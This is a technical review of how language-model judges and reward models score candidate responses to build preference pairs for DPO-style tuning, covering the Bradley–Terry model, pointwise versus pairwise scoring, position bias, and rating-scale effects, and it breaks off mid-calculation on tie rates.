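# Scoring schemes for preference data in preference tuning of language models

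## How preference pairs are made and what training does with them

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Preference tuning then uses thousands of comparisons called preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the model's probability of producing the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

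People once supplied most of these labels by comparing responses side by side. Increasingly, a language model scores several candidate responses instead, and a simple rule turns the scores into a pair. A scoring scheme is the full procedure for getting from responses to scores. It covers the criteria, the scale, whether the scorer sees one response at a time or several, how to extract a number from the scorer's output, and how to combine several numbers into one.

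### From a prompt to a pair

In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe how they made preference pairs for a family of openly released Japanese models. They sampled most of their prompts at random from their supervised fine-tuning data. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model generated four responses, with enough randomness that they differed. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then gave each response a whole-number helpfulness score from 1 to 10 or, for a set of safety prompts, a safety score from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They broke ties for the top or bottom score at random.

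Filtering before training can remove many prompts. For helpfulness, the team kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 6 and the chosen response scored at least 2 points higher than the rejected one. They also removed pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning a length bias.

In this pipeline, the candidates came from the same model that the pairs would later train. Researchers call that model the policy and its responses on-policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts a pair as on-policy if the current policy or a recent checkpoint generated the responses. Off-policy responses come from other models. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used four on-policy and four off-policy responses per prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 open-weight models from 12 families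 so that the candidates for each prompt would vary widely in content and quality.

Neither source is always better. On-policy pairs compare responses the policy might actually write, but a stronger model can supply better answers to learn from. In one comparison in *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved a Mistral base model more than the model's own responses did. The reverse was true for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) held the training method fixed and varied only the source of the responses. Its results supported the hypothesis that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing.

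### Who does the scoring

Human raters usually see two responses and pick one. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes variants in which raters can declare a tie, say how strong their preference is, or rank four or more responses at once. Human labels are expensive, and raters disagree. On several older human preference datasets, this disagreement limits any scorer's accuracy to between 60 and 70 percent.

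A judge is a language model with a prompt that tells it what to rate and how, so a developer can change its criteria quickly by rewriting the prompt. To make a reward model, developers take a copy of a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single real number, and train it on labelled pairs until the better response tends to get the higher number. Its criteria are stored in its weights, so changing them requires more training.

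Reward models and judges overlap, because a reward model's training labels can come from a judge, as well as from people or known correct answers (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). A reward model trained on a judge's labels also reflects the judge's scoring scheme. The two still differ in practice, because a reward model outputs a real number and rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, while a judge limited to five whole numbers often produces ties.

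### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from pairs, training needs an assumption that links quality to preference. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

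Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with a probability of about 73 percent, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with about 88 percent. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

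Reward model training uses this formula directly. For each pair, it adjusts the model to lower $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second stage then trains the policy to produce responses with high rewards without moving too far from its starting point.

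### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the goal of that second stage: high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before preference tuning. For any given reward, the policy that best meets this goal has a known formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the policy:

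$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The symbol $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same text. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute in practice. It depends on the prompt alone, though, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but that difference. What remains is the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to a response, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights. Putting it into the reward-model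 loss gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over the pairs in the dataset. The fraction inside $\hat r$ compares the policy with the reference model. It is above 1 if training has made the response more likely and below 1 if less likely. The loss falls as $\hat r$ for the chosen response rises relative to $\hat r$ for the rejected one.

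The gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights, makes the mechanism easier to see. For a single pair, the gradient is

$$-\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, so a step against this gradient pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The weight in front scales the update. It is large when the policy's implicit rewards put the two responses in the wrong order and small when they put them in the right order by a wide margin. For example, the weight is about 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and about 0.12 if the chosen response's is higher by 2. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical,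 so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of exactly one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could ruin the model's output.

A larger $\beta$ magnifies the implicit rewards, so the weight approaches zero after a smaller shift in the policy, and the policy stays closer to the reference. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5.

The loss constrains only the difference in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that this difference can grow even as the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. The rejected response therefore affects the result as much as the chosen one.

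### What training never sees

The loss in standard DPO uses only the label saying which response won, not the judge's scores. A 9 that beat an 8 is therefore treated the same way as a 9 that beat a 2. The weight in the gradient depends on the policy's own error, not on the judge's score gap. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In the first, the responses differ hugely in reward and the model gives the right order a probability of about 50 percent. In the second, they hardly differ, but the model gives the right order only 8 percent. The second pair gets the larger update, although its order hardly matters. Some newer losses do include the size of the gap.

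A scoring scheme can therefore affect the trained model in three ways. It influences which two responses form the pair, determines which of them is labeled "chosen", and, together with any filter, determines which prompts are dropped. Two schemes that produce the same pairs with the same labels will train the same model, even if their scores differ.

Scoring schemes that produce different pairs can lead to very different models. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) applied five ranking rules to one pool of candidates in an engine-design task, where a good design had to be feasible and also meet a condition on mass. They made 4,000 pairs with each rule and used each set to train a model of the same size with the same recipe. When a selector picked one design out of sixteen, the models' success rates ranged from 0.519 to 0.770. Cieślak and Łubiński also compared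 each rule's pairs with those of a stricter rule that treated feasibility as a gate. The rule that produced the best model matched the stricter rule on 65 percent of chosen candidates but only 15 percent of complete pairs, so the two rules differed mostly in which candidates they rejected. Five models from a single design task are weak evidence about chatbots, but the setup isolates the effect of the ranking rule well.

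Results on general chat data are similar. He et al. had one judge score responses under six sets of instructions and trained a model on each set of labels. Preference tuning raised the average benchmark score from 34.0 to between 40.3 and 43.5, depending on the judge's instructions. Melikidze et al. kept the prompts and training method fixed and varied how they selected each pair. Training on random pairs raised the mean score over four benchmarks by 0.046, from a base of 0.506, and training on pairs of the best and worst responses raised it by 0.111. They treat differences below 0.008 as noise.

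Tied scores can leave part of the selection to chance. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the best of several candidates for ordinary fine-tuning, not for preference pairs. When the judge could only answer yes or no, candidates tied for the top score in 77 to 78 percent of prompts, and most selections were random.

A scoring scheme can also discard most of the prompts. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) reports on 2,134 questions about European financial regulation, each with two answers that three judges rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judges agreed on the better answer for 858 questions. Requiring also that at least one judge score the answers at least 1.5 points apart left 359 questions for training, about a sixth of the total.

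### One prompt, five candidates, three pairs

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens within a single prompt. Suppose a user writes, "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Use fewer than 100 words and end with a question." The policy produces five candidates, and a judge scores them under three schemes. The first is one overall rating from 1 to 5. The second is the mean of four ratings from 1 to 5, for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The third is a checklist with one point for each "yes": fewer than 100 words, only words a child would know, a statement that air scatters blue light more than red, and a question at the end.

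| Candidate | Overall rating | Four aspect ratings | Aspect mean | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rich and engaging, 180 words, mentions "wavelengths", no question | 5 | 2, 4, 4, 5 | 3.75 | 1 of 4 |
| B: plain and correct, 60 words, ends with a question | 4 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.00 | 4 of 4 |
| C: precise, 90 words, textbook vocabulary, no question | 3 | 3, 5, 5, 4 | 4.25 | 2 of 4 |
| D: lively, 70 words, claims the sky reflects the sea, ends with a question | 2 | 5, 1, 2, 2 | 2.50 | 3 of 4 |
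| E: one line admitting that it does not know | 1 | 2, 4, 5, 1 | 3.00 | 2 of 4 |

Pairing the best candidate with the worst gives A over E under the overall rating, C over D under the aspect mean, and B over A under the checklist. Training on the first pair teaches the policy to favour a full answer over none, the second a true answer over a false one, and the third obeying the user's limits over writing something impressive. Candidate A is the response to imitate under the overall rating but the one to avoid under the checklist.

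If the developer also required a score gap of at least 2 points, the filter would keep the prompt under the overall rating, where the gap is 4, but drop it under the aspect mean, where the gap is 1.75. Averaging narrowed the gap because candidates that do badly on one quality often do well on another.

### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks come up constantly in experiments on preference data.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup with 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. The judge tends to prefer long answers. The baseline model's raw win rate was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was told to be detailed. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a regression that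 predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, and then sets the difference in length to zero. With this correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, which measures the same kind of preference on 500 harder prompts selected from those of real users. An AI judge compares each answer with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped.

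IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a simple program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 kinds of instruction. IFEval uses no judge, so it is a useful check on results from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A policy trained on one judge's choices may score well with another judge partly because the two favor similar responses. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, pairing the best response with the worst raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.289 and lowered the IFEval score by 0.016.

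RewardBench tests the scorer instead of the policy. Lambert and colleagues paired each prompt with a better and a worse response and measured preference accuracy, the share of prompts on which the scorer gives the better response the higher score. Guessing yields 50 percent. On most of its successor, RewardBench 2, the scorer must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25 percent. Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

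## Scoring one response, comparing two, or ranking several

A judge can rate candidate responses one at a time, two at a time or in larger groups. The choice affects how much work scoring takes, which errors the judge tends to make and what its scores mean.

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads the prompt and a single response and returns a score, such as 7 out of 9. In pairwise scoring, it reads two responses to the same prompt, labeled A and B, and usually picks one or, if the developer allows it, declares a tie. Some developers also ask the judge to say how much better the winner is or to score each response separately. In listwise scoring, the judge reads three or more responses together and ranks them or scores each one.

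Scoring $n$ candidates pointwise takes $n$ calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Candidates | Pointwise | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders | Listwise, if all fit in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 870 | 1 |

A developer can reduce the number of judge calls by comparing only some of the pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a tournament in which matches are chosen as the results come in. Ranking $m$ models this way takes on the order of $m \log m$ comparisons per instruction instead of $m^2$, and the rankings are almost as good as those from comparing every pair.

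Pointwise scores also carry more information than a preference. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that comparing two pointwise scores gives a preference. A preference can't be turned back into scores, because knowing that A beat B doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were useless, or which criteria each met.

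### Order effects

Pairwise verdicts often depend on which response comes first. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 newspaper articles at a fixed length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. They chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary each time, on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

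Most judges tended to favor the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. Zarei and colleagues think judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. Letting judges answer "equal" and adding a reflection step cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent.

Judges differ greatly in this respect. *BayesJudge* (2026) also tested judges on summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 samples, choosing the later summary both times on 794 of them and the earlier one both times on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent answers on 142 samples, with a much weaker lean. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's win rate departs from one half for 21 judges. This gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for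 Qwen 3 8B, and was generally lower for frontier and reasoning models. A judge that contradicts itself equally often in both directions would score zero, so a low figure shows only that a judge has no overall lean.

The usual correction is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped. If the judge returns scores, the developer can average them. If it gives A a 7 and B a 6 when A comes first, but A a 6 and B an 8 when B comes first, the averages are 6.5 and 7, so B wins. If the judge returns only verdicts, the developer can count a contradiction as a tie, as Bansal, Dang and Grover did in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Swapping removes the bias toward one position, but it can't recover a preference that the judge didn't have. If a judge contradicts itself on 53 percent of pairs, more than half become ties, which standard DPO can't use.

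Pointwise scoring also has order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines how scores shift with the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores or the criteria. To correct for this, it repeats the rating with rearranged lists so that each score appears equally often in each position. This bias is probably less harmful for making pairs, since all candidates are scored with the same list and none has a better position.

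### What a rival response changes

Seeing two responses together makes small differences easier to notice, including differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses four judges preferred. They then had the losing response rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35 percent of cases when comparing the pair, and in about 9 percent when scoring each response separately.

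Part of this stability may come from the coarseness of pointwise scores, which often tie and so rarely reverse the order of two responses. On pairs of equally good responses, the same judges gave identical pointwise scores 85 to 93 percent of the time, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of pairwise comparisons. Coarseness doesn't explain all of the stability, though. When Tripathi and colleagues made one response break some of the prompt's formatting rules and gave it an assertive tone, the two large judges became much worse at picking the compliant response in pairwise comparisons, while their pointwise accuracy held steady. All four judges were open models from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

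In listwise scoring, a third response can change the order of the other two. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank responses A and B together with a third, then replaced the third. The order of A and B reversed in 7 to 11 percent of cases when the third response came last, and in 14 to 17 percent when it came first. Adding a weak candidate to the list may therefore change which of the strong ones wins.

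### Cycles

Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No response is then the best, so a rule that pairs the best with the worst has nothing to select. Pointwise scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 10.8 percent of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6 percent with a 70-billion-parameter one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* points to position bias, the effect of response order on the judge's choice, as a key cause. It reports that for stronger judges, systematically swapping the order reduces cycles more than choosing it at random.

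Data from Zarei and colleagues support the same conclusion. Among sets of three summaries for which the judge picked the same winner in both orders on all three pairs, at most 1.7 percent contained a cycle. But few sets met this condition, with only 117 to 161 out of 800 doing so in the worst cases.

A developer can still get a full ranking from inconsistent verdicts by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them. This gives each response the score that best fits all its wins and losses, so a cycle of three equally strong verdicts gives three equal scores.

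### Comparing scores across prompts

Many pipelines compare scores from different prompts. For example, Liu and colleagues kept a prompt only if its best response scored above 6 out of 10. This filter makes sense only if a 6 means roughly the same thing for every prompt.

Relative verdicts don't provide this, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A brilliant answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another may both score 2. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, add that the spread of scores can also differ between prompts, since a judge may be more decisive about one set of candidates than another.

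A reward model that reads one response at a time doesn't necessarily score it on a fixed scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained some reward models on comparisons and others on ratings from 0 to 4. The models trained on ratings generally gave scores within that range, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. One model trained on comparisons gave scores from about −33.5 to 2.7, which were meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

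Pointwise scores from a judge share a scale because the judge applies the same instructions to every prompt. But the scale is consistent only if the judge is equally strict across prompts. If it is stricter about mathematics than poetry, for example, a threshold of 6 will remove too many mathematics prompts.

### The AIR experiment

The AIR study by He and colleagues tested which form of scoring trains a better model. It changed one step of data construction at a time, including the rating prompt, the averaging of scores and the score gap. The starting model was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning.

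For the rating-prompt experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored four responses to each instruction from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, using whole numbers from 0 to 9. He and colleagues then trained a separate model on the pairs from each rating prompt, keeping the instructions and the number of pairs the same. They used the standard DPO loss with $\beta$ set to 0.1, for one pass through the data. The averages below are on a 100-point scale and cover five benchmarks: MT-Bench, WildBench, Eurus, LiveBench and Arena-Hard.

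| Rating prompt | Responses in view | Additions to the prompt | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Basic | One | None | 43.45 |
| Pair-Explained | Two | Short list of pros and cons before scoring | 41.75 |
| Pair-Basic | Two | None | 41.47 |
| Pair-Guided | Two | Description of what each score range means | 41.30 |
| Pair-Guided-Explained | Two | Score descriptions and pros and cons | 41.23 |
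| Pair-Guided-Explained-Fine-Grained | Two | Yes-or-no questions written for the instruction, with explanations | 40.33 |

All six sets of labels improved on the starting model's 34.03. Plain pointwise scoring beat plain pairwise scoring by about 2 points. The pairwise prompts asked for a score from 0 to 9 for each response, not a verdict on which was better, and He and colleagues averaged the scores over both orders. The experiment therefore shows that scores were more useful when the judge saw one response alone than when it saw two together, but it doesn't compare scores with verdicts.

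He and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and again with instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Plain pointwise scoring came first both times, ahead of the best pairwise prompt by 1.5 and 0.7 points. The fine-grained prompt came last both times, though in the Qwen run this depends on correcting a printed average that doesn't match the prompt's five benchmark scores. The order of the other pairwise prompts changed from run to run, so the small differences between them mean little.

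He and colleagues conclude that simple prompts work best and that detailed guidelines do harm. But they tested guidelines and explanations only in pairwise prompts, so their results don't show how either would affect pointwise scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the judge, wrote the questions for fine-grained scoring, and better questions might have produced better labels. He and colleagues suggest that pairwise scoring did worse because two responses overload the judge's context, but they didn't test this explanation.

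### Lawyers' comparisons and rubric scores

A study of human experts found an advantage for comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers to assess answers to 30 legal tasks. To know the right order in advance, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The system prompt set the level for six qualities at once, such as depth of analysis and precision. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a detailed rubric that legal experts had written for it, or compared the same three in pairs.

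In comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time. With rubric scores, the better answer ranked higher 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, versus 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

Yang and colleagues report a much larger difference in rank correlation, which measures how closely the overall order for a task matches the intended order. It was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match. This difference exaggerates the advantage of comparisons, so the win rates are the fairer measure. In Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), the transcript of a talk on the study, first author Russell Yang explains that rank correlation grows with the number of raters. With enough raters, even those who are right only 51 percent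 of the time will produce a perfect order.

Length is a more serious complication, because the better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66 percent of the comparisons' advantage over chance, or 11 of the 17 percentage points, is associated with length, which leaves a win rate of about 56 percent. Some of the advantage associated with length may be legitimate, since a thorough legal analysis often has to be longer.

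On about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, the rubrics gave the same points to answers from two different quality levels. They awarded points for specific content, while the system prompt varied broader qualities such as nuance and willingness to take a position. The result may therefore be due more to these rubrics than to pointwise scoring in general.

### Earlier studies with both kinds of label

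Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo and human raters score responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs. They then converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one. For both the humans and the model, these preferences disagreed with the direct comparisons on nearly 60 percent of pairs.

Most of these disagreements involved a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The two methods produced opposite winners in only about 9 percent of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 14 percent for humans. Ratings also produced more ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both responses the same rating in 57 percent of pairs, while its comparisons produced ties in 47 percent, a figure that includes contradictory verdicts. For humans, the figures were 41 and 31 percent.

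Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When human evaluators compared the picks with a reference model's responses, the picks based on comparisons won 45.1 percent of the time and those based on ratings won 39.2 percent. When humans rated the responses instead, the picks based on ratings did slightly better, so an evaluation can favor the scoring method most like its own.

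This matters for the AIR result because MT-Bench and WildBench both rate one response at a time. But a match between training and evaluation can't explain why pointwise scoring also beat plain pairwise scoring on Arena-Hard, which compares responses. The gain there was 1.9 points in the main experiment and 4.1 and 1.8 points in the repeats.

Wang and colleagues found closer agreement between the two kinds of label. Their human annotators rated two responses for helpfulness and other qualities, then immediately said which was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. The differences in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the stated preferences (0.90). But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating on the five-point scale, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases, so the comparisons captured differences that the ratings missed.

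The advantage didn't carry over to the reward models. On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0 percent, and the best one trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. The comparison model's training data included how strong each preference was; without that information, it scored 91.5. Training the ratings model further on comparisons gave 93.7, and a further adjustment of the weights raised this to 94.1. Ratings and comparisons therefore seem to contain partly different information.

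### Why the results can all hold

The AIR study and JudgmentBench measured different outcomes. JudgmentBench tested whether raters could recover a known order among answers that were hard to tell apart, and it didn't train a model. The AIR study tested how good a model became after training on labels, but those labels didn't include the lawyers' judgments.

A method that separates close candidates better doesn't necessarily produce better training data. Random labeling errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias toward length or an assertive tone does not, and DPO can teach that bias to the policy. If pairwise scoring gives such features more influence, as the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues suggest, it could judge more close pairs correctly and still train a worse model. This is a plausible explanation of the AIR result, but nobody has tested it directly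 on these data.

The pointwise methods also differed. The best prompt in the AIR study asked for one overall score with no criteria, while the lawyers had to work through a long rubric. Neither study tested an expert's plain overall ratings against the same expert's plain comparisons.

Human and AI raters may also differ. A lawyer who has read several answers remembers them when scoring the next, whereas a judge model starts afresh with each call. Lawyers and models also often order answers differently. In JudgmentBench, the correlation between the lawyers' order and GPT-5.4's was only 0.200 with rubrics and 0.375 with comparisons. But differences between human and AI raters can't be the main explanation, because all eight AI judges that Yang and colleagues tested also had higher win rates with comparisons than with rubrics.

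For a developer who wants preference pairs from an AI judge, the AIR study is the more relevant evidence, because it measured the trained model and found the same result with a second judge and a second set of instructions. JudgmentBench is a good reason not to assume that this result also applies to expert labels or detailed rubrics.

### Combining comparisons with a shared scale

Schmidt and colleagues designed Rubric-Calibrated Preferences to get a fine-grained ranking within each prompt and a common scale across prompts. They developed it for search engines, where a judge decides how relevant each document is to a query.

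The judge reads documents in groups of ten and gives each document a score from −5 to 5. Only the differences between scores within a group are used, and a Bradley–Terry model combines them into one score per document, $\hat\theta_i$, which determines the order of the documents for that query. The judge also checks each document against five yes-or-no criteria, from easy ("Is its topic clearly related?") to demanding ("Does it treat the topic in depth?").

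The criteria are the same for every query, so they can serve as a common yardstick. Schmidt and colleagues borrow a model from educational testing, item response theory, which puts students on one scale by looking at their answers to shared questions. Here, documents take the place of students and criteria the place of questions. The probability that document $i$ meets criterion $c$ for query $j$ is

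$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j\hat\theta_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c)\big).$$

The number $\beta_c$ is the difficulty of the criterion, and $\gamma_c$ controls how sharply the criterion separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for all queries. Each query has its own $\alpha_j$, which shifts its scores up or down, and its own positive $\tau_j$, which stretches or compresses them. The calibrated score is $\tau_j\hat\theta_i + \alpha_j$.

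Two documents for different queries can have the same tournament score but different calibrated scores. If both have a tournament score of 1, the first document's calibrated score is 1 when its query has $\tau = 2$ and $\alpha = -1$, and the second's is −1.1 when its query has $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = -2$. For the criterion "directly answers the question", Schmidt and colleagues estimated a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16 on one set of benchmarks. With those values, the first document has about a 58 percent chance of meeting the criterion and the second about 11 percent. Calibration preserves the order within each query because it applies the same shift and stretch to every document's score.

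To test the method, 46 annotators graded documents without seeing the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after. The stretch factor varied about threefold between queries, so the same gap in raw tournament scores would have meant quite different things across queries.

In preference tuning, the same approach could use the calibrated scores to filter prompts and the tournament to choose between close responses. Schmidt and colleagues tested it only on search ranking. They suggest using the calibrated score as a reward for training language models but didn't train one.

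## How the rating scale shapes the scores

Developers choose very different scales for judges that score one response at a time, such as 1 to 5, 0 to 9, −3 to 3, 0 to 100, or decimals between 0 and 1. They also decide whether to describe every level in words or only the two ends, and whether the judge gives one overall number or adds up points. Each of these choices can change the scores, but only some of those changes alter the preference pairs.

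### Which changes alter the pairs

Suppose a judge gives four responses to one prompt the scores 9, 8, 6 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. The developer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and keeps the prompt only if the best score is above 6. The table shows the effects of three changes to the scores.

| Scores | A | B | C | D | Pair | Prompt kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
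| Original | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | A over D | Yes |
| Every score 3 points lower | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | A over D | No |
| Ten levels merged into five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | A over C or D | Yes, with the threshold halved to 3 |
| A and B trade places | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | B over D | Yes |

If the scores shift but keep their order, the chosen and rejected responses stay the same, but a fixed score threshold no longer works as intended. Stretching or squeezing the scores also keeps the pair the same, but it disrupts a rule that requires a minimum score gap. Merging levels gives C and D the same score, so the rejected response is picked from the two at random. If the order changes, the policy is trained to imitate a different response.

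### Where scores pile up

Judges rarely use a scale evenly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models rate a chosen and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset. Each model rated every response on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale. On the 1-to-10 scale, the chosen responses often averaged above 8, and with some judges even the rejected ones averaged between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

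A long rating scale may contain few useful levels. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 finding about GPT-4, which scored answers from 1 to 10 on the ELITR-Bench benchmark. Compared with human scores, its ratings fell into only three distinct groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, so a 6 meant much the same as a 10.

Allowing decimals doesn't spread the scores out evenly either. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) found in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* that the scores given by five recent models clustered at whole numbers and at the middle of the scale. The wording of a prompt can encourage middle scores. For political leaning, their prompt told the judge to use the midpoint whenever the evidence was absent, mixed or unclear, and 44 to 67 percent of the texts scored in the middle third of the scale. For the sentiment of movie reviews, which usually take a side, 8 to 27 percent did.

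### How often two responses tie

The more the scores bunch, the more often two responses tie. Let $p_j$ be the probability that a response receives level $j$ on a scale with $k$ levels. If the judge scores two responses independently, both receive level $j$ with probability $p_j \times p_j$. Adding this up over all levels gives the tie rate:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^2.$$

Suppose 2, 8, 30, 50 and 10 percent of responses receive levels 1 to 5. The tie rate is then

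$$0.0004 + 0.0064 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.3568,$$

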